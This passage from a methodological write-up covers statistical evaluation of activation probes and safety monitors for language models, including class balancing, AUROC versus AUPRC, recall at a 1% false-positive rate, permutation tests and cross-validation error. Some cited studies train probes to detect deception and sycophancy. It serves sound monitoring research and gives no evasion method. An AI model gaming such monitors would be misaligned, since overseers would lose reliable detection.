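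| Test data | Positives in training | AUROC gain from using all negatives | Recall gain at a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | 0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Balancing hurt performance when there were very few positives. With 50 or more, it hardly affected the AUROC but still lowered recall on dishonest answers. The running example's 32 training positives fall between these two ranges. Keeping the extra negatives didn't clearly help on text messages, perhaps because the probes had learned details of ordinary office email.

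The linear probes in this experiment used class weights, so the two classes had equal total influence whether or not Tyagi and Heimersheim discarded negatives. For these probes, the comparison therefore measures how much the extra negatives help rather than the effect of the class ratio.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, made the opposite comparison, keeping all the training data and changing only the weights. Their linear probes predicted whether a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, would label a model's response unsafe. They used two sets of 1,000 prompts, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and trained on 600 prompts from each. Across the six models that answered them, between 2.0% and 12.2% of responses were unsafe. Each probe measured how close a response's activations were to those of 600 reference examples,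 which let them apply a probe trained on one language model to another.

| Dataset | Probe applied to | Change in AUROC from class weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | The same model | +0.004 |
| BeaverTails | Other models | −0.021 |
| Toxic-chat | The same model | −0.002 |
| Toxic-chat | Other models | −0.009 |

On the model they were trained on, the probes ranked responses almost equally well with and without weighting, as expected from the intercept argument. Weighting lowered performance more on other models, which suggests that it changed the learned direction somewhat, in a way that transferred less well. The two studies suggest that when balancing lowers a linear probe's AUROC, losing negative examples is a more likely cause than changing the class ratio.

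More complicated classifiers can benefit from balancing. Bakker and Louizos also tried an attention probe, which learns which tokens to focus on when classifying a response. Class weighting helped this probe substantially. They suggest that when unsafe responses are rare, learning which tokens reveal them barely reduces the training loss. Even with weighting, the attention probe performed worse overall than the linear one.

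Mishra and colleagues compared six ways to fine-tune text classifiers on their prompt-response pairs, of which 3.6% were harmful. They tested an ordinary loss, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, a combination of weighting and oversampling, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. Oversampling and undersampling raised the share of harmful pairs to 20%, short of an even split. Undersampling the 29,710 training pairs to reach that share discards about 85% of the harmless ones.

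For each of five classifiers, the option with the highest recall on validation data was selected, using the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) to choose between options within 0.02 of each other. Oversampling was selected for two classifiers, the ordinary, weighted and focal losses for one each, and undersampling for none. The best classifier, Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned with a weighted loss, had an AUPRC of 0.885.

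This is weak evidence about ranking. Recall depends on the threshold, and the main results give test scores only for the winning option, so the size of its advantage is unclear. The ordinary loss also won for one classifier, even though Mishra and colleagues say plain fine-tuning works poorly with so few harmful examples.

Loffredo and colleagues' theory is consistent with the choice not to undersample. In every case they calculated, discarding negatives until the classes were equal in size was worse than equalizing them by oversampling positives or by combining the two methods. The combination did best when the imbalance was severe. They judged the methods by balanced accuracy, though, so these results don't show how much each method would reduce AUROC.

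The class ratio can matter more when the training method doesn't use labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested such methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on a separate, labelled set of simple number comparisons reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. The intercept argument doesn't cover these methods because it assumes a model fitted to labels. A team without labels couldn't use balanced subsampling either, because it wouldn't know which examples to discard.

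### What it means if the AUROC survives

Suppose the cross-validated AUROC is 0.80 with all the training data and 0.79 after balancing. The similar scores would be strong evidence against an imbalance artefact only if balancing would usually lower the AUROC when such an artefact was present. It is hard to name an artefact for which this holds in a linear probe. Prevalence doesn't inflate the expected AUROC of a fixed scorer, and a change in the intercept doesn't affect the ranking. A probe that had learned only that most transcripts are harmless would have an AUROC of about 0.5 before balancing, so learning the class balance could not explain the 0.80.

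Balancing does not remove the more plausible errors. If harmful transcripts tend to be longer and the probe detects length, a random sample of 32 harmless transcripts will still be shorter on average. If copies of the harmful transcripts are in several folds, balancing keeps all of them, because it discards only harmless transcripts. If the team used all 2,000 labels to pick the 20 best of 4,096 noise features, a balanced probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.9.

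Balancing can even hurt probes that rely on real signal more than probes that rely on shortcuts. In the earlier calculation, balancing lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.78 with 10 features but to 0.73 with 4,096. A shortcut such as length may show up strongly in a few features, and 64 transcripts are enough to learn it. Real evidence of harm may be spread thinly over thousands of features, in which case the probe needs more data to find it. A team that trusts only probes that still perform well after balancing could end up preferring those that rely on shortcuts.

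### What it means if the AUROC falls or rises

The calculation predicts a fall from 0.80 to 0.73 for real signal spread over 4,096 features, so the fall doesn't show that the original score was an artefact. It could also come from a regularisation penalty that the team didn't retune, or from an unlucky subsample if the team drew only one.

Two further analyses can help explain a fall in AUROC. The first trains a weighted probe on all 1,600 transcripts, which equalises the influence of the classes without discarding data. If its AUROC stays at 0.80, the new class ratio is probably not the cause. This comparison is uninformative if the penalty is very weak and the probe separates the training data perfectly, because class weights then barely affect the learned direction. The second trains weighted probes with 32, 128, 512 and 1,568 harmless transcripts, retuning the penalty each time. An AUROC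 that climbs steadily and then levels off suggests that the smaller training sets lacked information.

The AUROC can also rise after balancing. One possible reason is that a complicated classifier, such as the attention probe, had failed to learn from so few positives. Another is that balancing removes the bias in pooled AUROC caused by folds with unequal shares of positives. Every training set is then half harmful, so a model that predicts only the training prevalence gives every transcript a score of 0.5 and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Without balancing, the same model's AUROC in leave-one-out cross-validation is 0.

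The probability correction can bring this bias back. In leave-one-out, b is 39/1,960 when the held-out transcript is harmful and 40/1,959 when it is harmless. The correction turns a score of 0.5 into the original training prevalence, which is lower when the held-out transcript is harmful, so the AUROC is 0 again. The team should compute its pooled AUROC from the uncorrected scores, or use the same value of b for every transcript.

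## Balanced test sets and the real base rate

Balancing the test data without changing the training data or the classifier's scores leaves the expected AUROC the same. Suppose a team has held-out scores for 40 harmful and 1,960 harmless transcripts, with an AUROC of about 0.80. It keeps all 40 harmful transcripts, draws 40 harmless ones at random, and computes the AUROC on those 80. The average over such draws equals the full-data AUROC, so a result near 0.80 is expected and isn't evidence about whether imbalance inflated the original score.

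### Why the average AUROC stays the same

The full-data AUROC is the average, over all 1,960 harmless transcripts, of the share of the 40 harmful transcripts that score above each one, counting ties as half. The AUROC on a balanced subset is the average of the same shares over the 40 harmless transcripts that the team drew. Every harmless transcript is equally likely to be drawn, so the average balanced-subset AUROC over all possible draws is exactly the full-data AUROC.

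The earlier example, with positives scored 0.9 and 0.4 and negatives scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, has an AUROC of 0.83. The three ways to keep two of the three negatives give AUROCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which also average 0.83.

The argument works for any scores, including those from a probe that detects transcript length or was trained on copies of the test data. If a leak has raised the AUROC to 0.80, the balanced subsets will also average 0.80.

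Balancing adds noise to the AUROC. With no signal, the standard error for a fixed scorer is 0.065 on one balanced draw, compared with 0.046 on all the data. If the full-data AUROC is 0.80 and the scores in each class follow normal curves of equal width, single draws will mostly fall between 0.73 and 0.87. Averaging 100 draws gives a result within about 0.01 of the 0.80 the team already had from the full data. The small spread of that average understates the uncertainty, because every draw contains the same 40 harmful transcripts. Having so few of them is enough to give the AUROC a standard error of about 0.03.

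Discarding some negatives can make sense when scoring takes a lot of compute, as with a large prompted language model. With 40 positives and 400 negatives, the standard error when the classifier has no signal is 0.048, almost as low as with 1,960 negatives.

The identity requires the harmless transcripts to be drawn at random. If the team instead picks ones that resemble the harmful transcripts in topic or length, the AUROC may fall substantially. That can be a useful experiment, but it changes the kind of harmless transcripts in the test set as well as their number.

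### Precision, F1 and accuracy

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does depend on the class ratio. It is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds that an alarm is correct = (positives / negatives) × (recall / false-positive rate)

Suppose a probe catches 80% of harmful transcripts and has a 5% false-positive rate. In a balanced set of 40 harmful and 40 harmless transcripts, it flags 32 harmful and 2 harmless ones, so its precision is 94%. With 1,960 harmless transcripts instead, or 49 per harmful one, it flags 32 harmful and 98 harmless ones, and its precision is 25%. The odds that a flagged transcript is harmful equal recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 16, times the ratio of harmful to harmless transcripts, so they fall from 16:1 to 16:49.

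| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 | 87.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 0.71 | 93.5% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.38 | 94.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 95.0% |

The probe and its threshold are the same in every row. Precision and F1 fall as positives become rarer, while accuracy rises towards 95%, the probe's accuracy on harmless transcripts. To keep 94% precision at 2% prevalence without losing recall, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1%.

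*The Role of Balanced Training and Testing Data Sets for Binary Classifiers* recommends AUROC, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predicted and true labels) for imbalanced test data. The first two don't depend on the class ratio, but the Matthews coefficient does. For this probe, it falls from 0.76 on the balanced set to 0.43 at 2% prevalence.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) report results on both natural and balanced test sets. They asked three language models whether single sentences were harmful. One dataset had 119,675 online comments, of which 10.78% were toxic. For the balanced version, they discarded non-toxic comments at random, repeated this with five seeds, and averaged the results.

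| Model | Precision, natural set | Precision, balanced set | Balanced precision predicted from the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.4% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.3% | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 76.5% | 76.8% |

The last column applies the odds formula to the precision on the natural set. The results are within half a percentage point of the measured values, so the five rounds of subsampling added almost no information beyond what the formula gives.

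Discarding only negatives should not change recall, but recall changed slightly on these comments and more on the other two datasets. Qwen's recall on a hate-speech dataset rose from 70.5% to 78.8%. Something other than the number of negatives must have differed between the two evaluations, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser don't explain what.

Balanced sets can help with comparisons between datasets. On balanced sets, Llama's F1 was 73 for hate speech, 71 for offensive language and 86 for toxicity, so toxicity was the easiest to detect. On the natural sets, the scores were 62, 58 and 44. Toxicity scored lowest there, but it was also by far the rarest of the three. Comparing recall and false-positive rates would have given the same answer as balancing, without discarding data.

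A team with only a balanced test set can use the odds formula to estimate precision in deployment, but only roughly. Two false alarms among 40 harmless transcripts are compatible with a true false-positive rate from 0.6% to 17%. At 2% prevalence and 80% recall, precision could then be from 9% to 73%. With 98 false alarms among 1,960 harmless transcripts, the range narrows to 21% to 29%. The team also needs to know the prevalence in deployment, which may be far below the 2% in a dataset that reviewers assembled to study harm.

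### Recall at a low false-positive rate

Human reviewers can check only a limited number of alarms, so a monitor often has to run at a false-positive rate of 1% or less. The team can then report recall at a 1% false-positive rate, with the threshold set so that at most 19 of the 1,960 harmless transcripts score above it.

Recall at a false-positive rate of at most 1% doesn't depend on the class ratio, but the number of negatives limits how precisely a team can set the threshold. With 40 negatives, the false-positive rate can only change in steps of 2.5%. Staying within the 1% limit therefore means setting the threshold at the score of the highest-scoring harmless transcript, so a single odd transcript determines the result.

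A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores can have a true recall of 50% at a 1% false-positive rate. If the team sets the threshold for that rate using all 1,960 negatives, recall on new positives will usually be between 43% and 56%. With 40 random negatives, it will usually be between 18% and 83%. Averaging over many balanced draws still overestimates recall, at about 56%, because the highest score among 40 negatives is, on average, lower than the cutoff for the top 1% of negatives.

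Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, report recall at a 1% false-positive rate beside each AUROC, except on test sets with fewer than 100 negatives. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The table shows results on test data that differed from the training data. The probes use either logistic regression or the difference between class averages, and they either average over tokens or read only the last one. The final column gives the recall that each AUROC would imply if the two classes' scores followed normal curves of equal width.

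| Behaviour | Probe | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall implied by normal curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | Logistic, averaged | 0.706 | 7.8% | 6% |
| Deception | Class averages, last token | 0.669 | 1.1% | 4% |
| High stakes | Logistic, averaged | 0.774 | 5.1% | 10% |
| High stakes | Class averages, averaged | 0.737 | 2.3% | 8% |
| High stakes | Logistic, last token | 0.686 | 5.5% | 5% |
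| Sycophancy | Class averages, averaged | 0.802 | 1.8% | 13% |

Random guessing would have a recall of about 1% at this threshold, so the deception probe with an AUROC of 0.669 is hardly better than guessing here. Ranking probes by AUROC can also give the wrong order for use in a monitor. Among the high-stakes probes, the one with an AUROC of 0.686 catches more than twice as many positives as the one with 0.737.

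All three test sets have equal numbers of positives and negatives, so imbalance can't explain the gap between AUROC and recall. AUROC averages over all thresholds, and most of them allow far too many false positives for a monitor. However, the balanced sets make precision look higher than it would be in practice. At the 1% threshold, the high-stakes probe with an AUROC of 0.774 has a precision of 84% on balanced data. If 2% of conversations were high-stakes, its precision would be 9%.

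### The dispute over AUPRC

AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes the best-known case for using AUPRC when positives are rare. It compares two sets of 20 examples. A classifier has a precision of 0.60 on the set with 10 positives and 10 negatives, but only 0.33 on the set with 5 positives and 15 negatives. Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both, so the ROC plot doesn't show the drop. Saito and Rehmsmeier object that readers see a low false-positive rate and wrongly infer that most alarms are correct.

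Gupta and Buscaldi go further and treat AUPRC as the main metric because, they say, imbalance makes AUROC too optimistic. The choice of metric affects which of their detectors scores higher. A simple neural network had the higher AUROC (0.900 versus 0.895), but a larger one based on the language model BERT had the higher AUPRC (0.362 versus 0.330). Both comparisons come from a single seed.

Richardson and colleagues trace the claim of optimism to an aside in a paper by Davis and Goadrich, who supported it only with the intuition that many extra false positives may barely raise the false-positive rate. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that recommend AUPRC for imbalanced data, and 302 of them cited no source that makes this recommendation.

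Their own objection is mathematical. Set the threshold at the score of a randomly drawn positive. Then

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × the expected value of (false-positive rate / share of all examples above the threshold)

The corresponding formula for AUROC uses the false-positive rate without dividing it by the share of examples above the threshold. That division makes AUPRC give far more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where the share is small. If a harmless transcript ranks first and a harmful one second, swapping them raises the AUROC by 1/78,400 and the AUPRC (calculated as average precision) by 0.0125. If a harmless transcript ranks 1,000th and the 39th of the 40 harmful transcripts ranks 1,001st, swapping them raises the AUROC by the same amount but the AUPRC by only 0.000001.

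Whether that weighting is a fault depends on the use. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and people act only on the top-ranked items, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly trials. They recommend AUROC when a missed case is the greater danger, or when nobody knows yet how the classifier will be used. A safety monitor with a small review budget is closer to the chemists' case. But a team that knows its review budget can measure recall at that budget directly, which is easier to interpret than an average that includes thresholds the team won't use.

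Another drawback of AUPRC is that tuning by it can favor data sources with more positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. On real datasets the effect was mild and mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and stronger where prevalence differed more. A safety team that tuned a monitor by AUPRC could therefore neglect traffic in which harm is unusually rare.

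AUPRC is also difficult to compare between datasets because it changes with prevalence even if the classifier doesn't. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores has an AUPRC of about 0.51 on the full dataset and 0.95 on a balanced subset. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting prevalence from AUPRC and, separately, dividing AUPRC by prevalence, but neither removed the dependence. Gupta and Buscaldi describe their AUPRC of 0.362 as 15 times the score of a random detector. At 50% prevalence, even a perfect detector would score only twice as high as a random one.

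Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC instead, which covers only false-positive rates up to a limit such as 10% and is rescaled so that a random classifier still scores 0.5. In their simulations, this measure distinguished two classifiers that had the same AUROC but differed at the top of the ranking, and it didn't change with prevalence.

### Permutation tests for AUPRC and recall

The label-permutation test works the same way with the AUPRC or the recall in place of the AUROC, except that the null distributions are different.

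The null mean of AUPRC is slightly above the prevalence. For a random ranking of N transcripts, n₁ of them positive, the expected average precision is

[H + (N − H)(n₁ − 1)/(N − 1)] / N

where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. This gives 0.024 for the running example. For a single fold with 8 positives and 392 negatives it gives 0.034, well above the prevalence of 0.02. The null distribution is also skewed, because one harmful transcript that happens to rank first adds 0.025 to the score by itself. A p-value calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the shuffles would therefore be unreliable, and the team should count shuffles instead.

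Recall at a 1% false-positive rate has a coarse null distribution. A useless fixed scorer catches an average of 0.4 of the 40 harmful transcripts. It catches two or more about 6.5% of the time and three or more about 0.9% of the time, so a probe has to catch at least three for its recall to be significant at the 5% level. With a balanced subset of 40 negatives, it would have to catch at least five, because so few negatives make the threshold much less certain.

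AUROC and recall can differ in significance because AUROC measures ranking across all transcripts, while recall at a 1% threshold depends only on which harmful transcripts score above it. The probe with an AUROC of 0.62 (p = 0.006) catches about one harmful transcript at that threshold, which is not significant. Suppose another probe gives its highest scores to 4 of the harmful transcripts and ranks the other 36 at random. Its AUROC is 0.55, with a p-value of about 0.14, but its recall has a p-value of about 0.001. If those 4 transcripts all came from one type of attack, the probe would be worth deploying against that attack.

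Some researchers subtract a permuted-label baseline from the score. Crawford, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread redundancy in -omics profiles of cancer mutation states*, did this for classifiers that use molecular measurements to predict whether a tumour has a mutation in a given gene. They trained each classifier on real and on permuted labels and reported the difference in AUPRC. They shuffled labels only within each cancer type, and separately in the training and test sets, so each set kept its original number of positives. Their classifiers also received the cancer type as a feature, so a model trained on permuted labels could still learn which cancers often have the mutation. The difference therefore shows how much the molecular measurements improve prediction beyond the cancer type alone.

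To test the difference, Crawford and colleagues ran four-fold cross-validation twice and compared the eight pairs of scores with a t-test. Classifiers using gene activity beat the baseline for 120 of 268 cancer-related genes at a corrected threshold of 0.001. A t-test assumes the differences are independent, but the training sets overlapped and each tumour appeared in the test data twice. The strict threshold gives some protection, since they chose it so that no gene with a higher score on permuted labels than on the real ones would count as significant.

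A safety team can avoid the problem by running 1,000 shuffles and counting how many score at least as high as the real labels. If the probe in the running example has an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores, its AUPRC is about 0.11, which is 0.09 above the null mean. Subtracting the null mean doesn't change the p-value, because it shifts the real score and every shuffled score by the same amount.

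## Repeating cross-validation over seeds, and combining the checks

Suppose the team runs five-fold cross-validation with ten random seeds, and all ten AUROCs lie between 0.77 and 0.83. The score is stable when the team splits the same 2,000 transcripts differently. The ten runs don't show how much the score would change if the dataset had a different 40 harmful transcripts, and that change is usually larger.

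### What a seed can and cannot vary

A seed sets the starting point of a program's random number generator. In the running example, it determines which transcripts go into which fold and which harmless transcripts a balanced subsample keeps. For a neural network, it also sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Initial weights don't affect a regularised logistic regression, because its training loss has a single minimum.

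No seed changes which 40 harmful transcripts the reviewers found. If these happen to be unusually blatant, the AUROC is too high with every seed. (The exception is a study that has thousands of positives and uses the seed to draw 40 of them.)

Leave-one-out cross-validation can split the data in only one way, so a logistic regression without subsampling gets exactly the same AUROC with every seed. If the dataset has only three positives, that AUROC is still very uncertain, even though its spread over seeds is zero.

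Averaging over seeds reduces only one of the two sources of variation:

variance of the mean AUROC = variance between datasets + (variance between seeds / number of seeds)

For a fixed scorer with an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores, the AUROC estimate has a standard error of about 0.035 with 40 positives and 1,960 negatives. Suppose the AUROC also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. The total standard error is then 0.040 with one seed, 0.036 with ten and 0.035 with a thousand. Dividing 0.02 by the square root of the number of seeds gives only 0.006 with ten seeds and 0.0006 with a thousand, because it leaves out the 0.035 sampling error.

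Treating seeds as independent observations can make a useless probe look highly significant. If the mean AUROC over ten seeds is 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a t-test against 0.5 gives t = 4.7, and with 100 seeds it would give t = 15. But a useless fixed scorer gets at least 0.53 on this dataset about a quarter of the time.

Repeating cross-validation is still worthwhile, because it makes the result depend less on any single split. The team should report the mean over all seeds, since picking the best seed would bias the result upwards.

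### A corrected standard error

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, give a simple correction for results from overlapping splits. Suppose there are J test results, each with variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

The usual sample variance S² estimates v(1 − ρ), because a component that all J results share doesn't make them differ from each other. The variance of the mean is therefore

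S² × [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

The data don't reveal ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio set it to the share of examples in the test set, which is how much two random test sets overlap on average. This gives

corrected variance = S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)

Repeating five-fold cross-validation over ten seeds gives 50 AUROCs. If their standard deviation is 0.06, the naive standard error is 0.06/√50, or 0.0085. Each fold has 400 test transcripts and 1,600 training transcripts, so the corrected standard error is 0.06 × √(1/50 + 400/1,600), or 0.031.

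| Seeds | Fold results | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.0085 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.0027 | 0.030 |

With a mean AUROC of 0.80 and ten seeds, the naive 95% interval is 0.78 to 0.82, and the corrected one is 0.74 to 0.86. Adding seeds barely narrows the corrected interval, because the term n_test/n_train stays at 0.25.

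The correction is approximate here because Nadeau and Bengio derived it for independent random splits, whereas the five test folds of one seed never overlap. For a fixed scorer and a metric that averages over examples, the exact factor for ten seeds of five folds is 0.245, not the correction's 0.27, so the corrected standard error is about 5% too large. With a single seed, the corrected standard error is 50% too large and the naive formula is exact. Neither calculation includes the correlation between fitted probes that share training data. Both also assume a metric that averages over examples, whereas AUROC averages over pairs.

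### What cross-validation estimates

A better formula can't remove the problem entirely. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) prove in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator computed from the errors of one cross-validation run is unbiased for every distribution of data. They distinguish the variance σ² of a single held-out error, the covariance ω between two errors in the same fold, and the covariance γ between errors in different folds. With n examples in folds of m, the variance of the average error is

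[σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / n

One dataset isn't enough to estimate all three terms. If all the errors covary positively, they rise or fall together, and in a single run this looks the same as a higher or lower true error rate.

Cross-validation also estimates the error of a training procedure better than the error of a particular classifier. In *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023) show that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validated error is closer to the average error of models trained on other datasets of the same kind than to the error of the model at hand. They also found that the usual confidence intervals can miss the true error far too often, and propose a nested form of cross-validation to widen them.

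After cross-validation, the team will probably train a final probe on all 40 harmful transcripts and deploy it. The AUROC of 0.80 estimates how well probes trained this way perform, but it does not test the final probe. Testing that probe requires harmful transcripts that were not used to train it.

### The bootstrap, and how it fails with few positives

The bootstrap treats the dataset as if it were the whole population. The team draws 2,000 transcripts from its 2,000 with replacement and computes the AUROC from their held-out scores. It repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Unlike a new seed, each draw changes which harmful transcripts are included. A typical draw contains about 25 of the 40, some more than once.

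If the transcripts come in groups, the team has to draw whole groups. With 400 prompts and five responses to each, it draws 400 prompts with replacement and takes all their responses.

A bootstrap draw may contain no positives, in which case its AUROC is undefined. In a large dataset, this happens in about 13% of draws if the dataset has two positives, 5% if it has three and 0.03% if it has eight. Drawing positives and negatives separately prevents this but doesn't add information. With three positives, there are only ten different sets of positives to draw. If all three score above every negative, every draw has an AUROC of 1.00, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. Even when the scores overlap, the bootstrap standard error is about 18% too small with three positives, compared with 1% too small with 40.

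Vera's probes, which predict whether a language model answers correctly, had test sets of 40 questions out of 200. Mistral-7B got only 13 of the 200 right when asked to answer multiple-choice algebra questions directly, so its test set probably had two or three positives. Some bootstrap draws contained a single class, and Vera reports an AUROC of 0.74 with no interval. With so few positives, the AUROC of a scorer that guesses at random would have a standard error of about 0.2, so 0.74 is weak evidence of a signal.

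Even where there was an interval, it was wide. On school arithmetic questions, Mistral's probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data and 0.57 on the test data, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.79. Vera also trained probes on shuffled labels, and their test AUROCs across 18 settings were between 0.49 and 0.60. Vera presents this as support for the pipeline, and it is evidence against a gross leak. But AUROCs from single shuffles should have a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a test set of 40, and the standard deviation of the 18 values is only 0.03. Each value is probably an average over several shuffles, which hides the spread needed to judge whether 0.57 is unusual.

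Vera's paper also gives two different results for Llama 3.1 8B on the algebra questions when the model reasoned step by step. The main results list an AUROC of 0.61, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.72, and mark it as above chance. The robustness check lists 0.46, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.64. The narrower interval would fit a test on all 200 questions instead of 40.

A bootstrap that resamples held-out scores leaves the fitted probes unchanged, so it misses the variation that comes from training. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) measured how this affects false positives in simulations of a probe-based test for whether a language model has already seen a benchmark's questions. With no real effect and a 5% significance level, a bootstrap with fixed probes gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, depending on the setting. A permutation test that refitted the probe gave them in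 2.0% to 2.5%.

Refitting the probe for every bootstrap draw can cause a different error. A draw contains duplicates, so with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, about 55% of the held-out transcripts would also have a copy in the training data. To prevent this, the team has to assign all copies of a transcript to the same fold.

### One procedure for all the checks

The team can run the shuffles, seeds and balanced subsamples in one procedure. The shuffle has to be the outermost loop, and each run should return only the mean AUROC.

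```
function mean_auroc(features, labels):
    results = empty list
    for seed in 1 to 10:
        split the data into 5 folds, stratified by labels,
            keeping related transcripts together
        for each fold:
            for draw in 1 to 20:
                sample = all positives outside the fold
                         + equally many random negatives outside it
                fit scaling, feature selection and probe on sample
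                score the whole fold and add its AUROC to results
    return the mean of results

real = mean_auroc(features, labels)
b = 0
repeat 1,000 times:
    shuffled = labels, shuffled in a way that fits the groups
    if mean_auroc(features, shuffled) >= real:
        b = b + 1
p = (1 + b) / (1,000 + 1)
```

Each shuffled set of labels has to stay the same across all ten seeds. If the team drew a new shuffle for every seed, the chance deviations in the ten results would largely cancel when averaged, and the null distribution's standard deviation would fall from about 0.046 to 0.015. The real labels are the same for every seed, so averaging wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in their mean score this way. A useless probe would then appear significant at the 5% level about 30% of the time.

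The opposite mistake is to compare a mean with a null distribution of single folds. Jiménez-Mesa, Ramírez and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning in Current Neuroimaging*, tested classifiers that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. For ten-fold cross-validation, they built the null distribution from 1,000 single-fold errors (100 shuffles of ten folds), but derived the real result from 20 runs. They treated folds separately to capture the method's total variance. Single folds vary much more than means, so this makes the p-values too large. In the running example, an AUROC of 0.62 has a p-value of 0.005 against the correct null distribution and 0.12 against single folds. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues found that cross-validation had less power than their alternative method, and this mismatch may be part of the reason.

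The permutation p-value doesn't need Nadeau and Bengio's correction when the real and shuffled runs use the same procedure. The training sets then overlap by the same amount in both kinds of run, so the null distribution already includes the effect of the overlap. The correction applies to the confidence interval around the AUROC.

The repetitions should cover every random step in the analysis. Braun's statistic subtracts a baseline estimated from a random split of questions the model is assumed not to have seen. The permutation test at first held that baseline fixed. When Braun re-estimated it with other split seeds in four analyses, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. Widening the null distribution to include this variation raised the p-value of the paper's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

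### The cost, and cheaper versions

The full procedure needs 1,000 × 10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000,000 fits, plus 1,000 for the real labels. On one processor, this takes just under three hours if each fit takes a hundredth of a second, and more than 11 days if each fit takes a second.

| Procedure | Fits on shuffled labels |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 shuffles, 10 seeds, 5 folds, 20 draws | 1,000,000 |
| The same with 1 draw per fold | 50,000 |
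| 1,000 shuffles, 1 seed, 5 folds, 1 draw | 5,000 |
| 100 shuffles, 1 seed, 5 folds, 1 draw | 500 |

The easiest way to reduce computation is to use one draw instead of 20. The mean AUROC still describes a probe trained on 64 transcripts, and averaging over ten seeds already removes most of the noise from the draws. The team can also skip subsampling, since balancing rarely improves a linear probe's ranking.

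Ojala and Garriga's scheme saves more computation by running cross-validation 10 times on the real labels but only once on each of 100 shuffles. With five folds and no subsampling, this takes only 550 fits. The null distribution is slightly too wide because it consists of single runs, while the real result is a mean of ten. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.02, the null standard deviation rises from 0.046 to 0.050, and the p-value for an AUROC of 0.62 rises from 0.005 to 0.008. The scheme is therefore usually a little conservative, but this is acceptable given that it needs only a tenth of the runs per shuffle.

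### The ridge-regression shortcut

Ridge regression makes refitting almost free. It fits a linear probe by minimising squared error plus a penalty λ on the squared weights, with labels coded as +1 and −1. The weights have an exact formula,

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the training activations, y the training labels, and I is the identity matrix. A held-out transcript's score is x·w, which is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights in that sum depend on the activations and the penalty but not on the labels.

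Suppose a held-out transcript's score is a weighted sum of the labels of three training transcripts, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, where harmful transcripts are labelled +1 and the rest −1. If only the first is harmful, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. If a shuffle moves the harmful label to the second transcript, the score becomes −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.2. Refitting the probe on the shuffled labels would give exactly the same score, so there is no need to refit it.

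Braun puts these weights into a matrix with one row and one column per example, with zeros wherever two examples are in the same fold. Multiplying the matrix by a shuffled list of labels gives all the held-out scores for that shuffle. With 2,000 examples and 2,048 features, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and running 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for refitting. The running example has the same number of transcripts, so ten seeds and 1,000 shuffles should take a few minutes, even with twice as many features.

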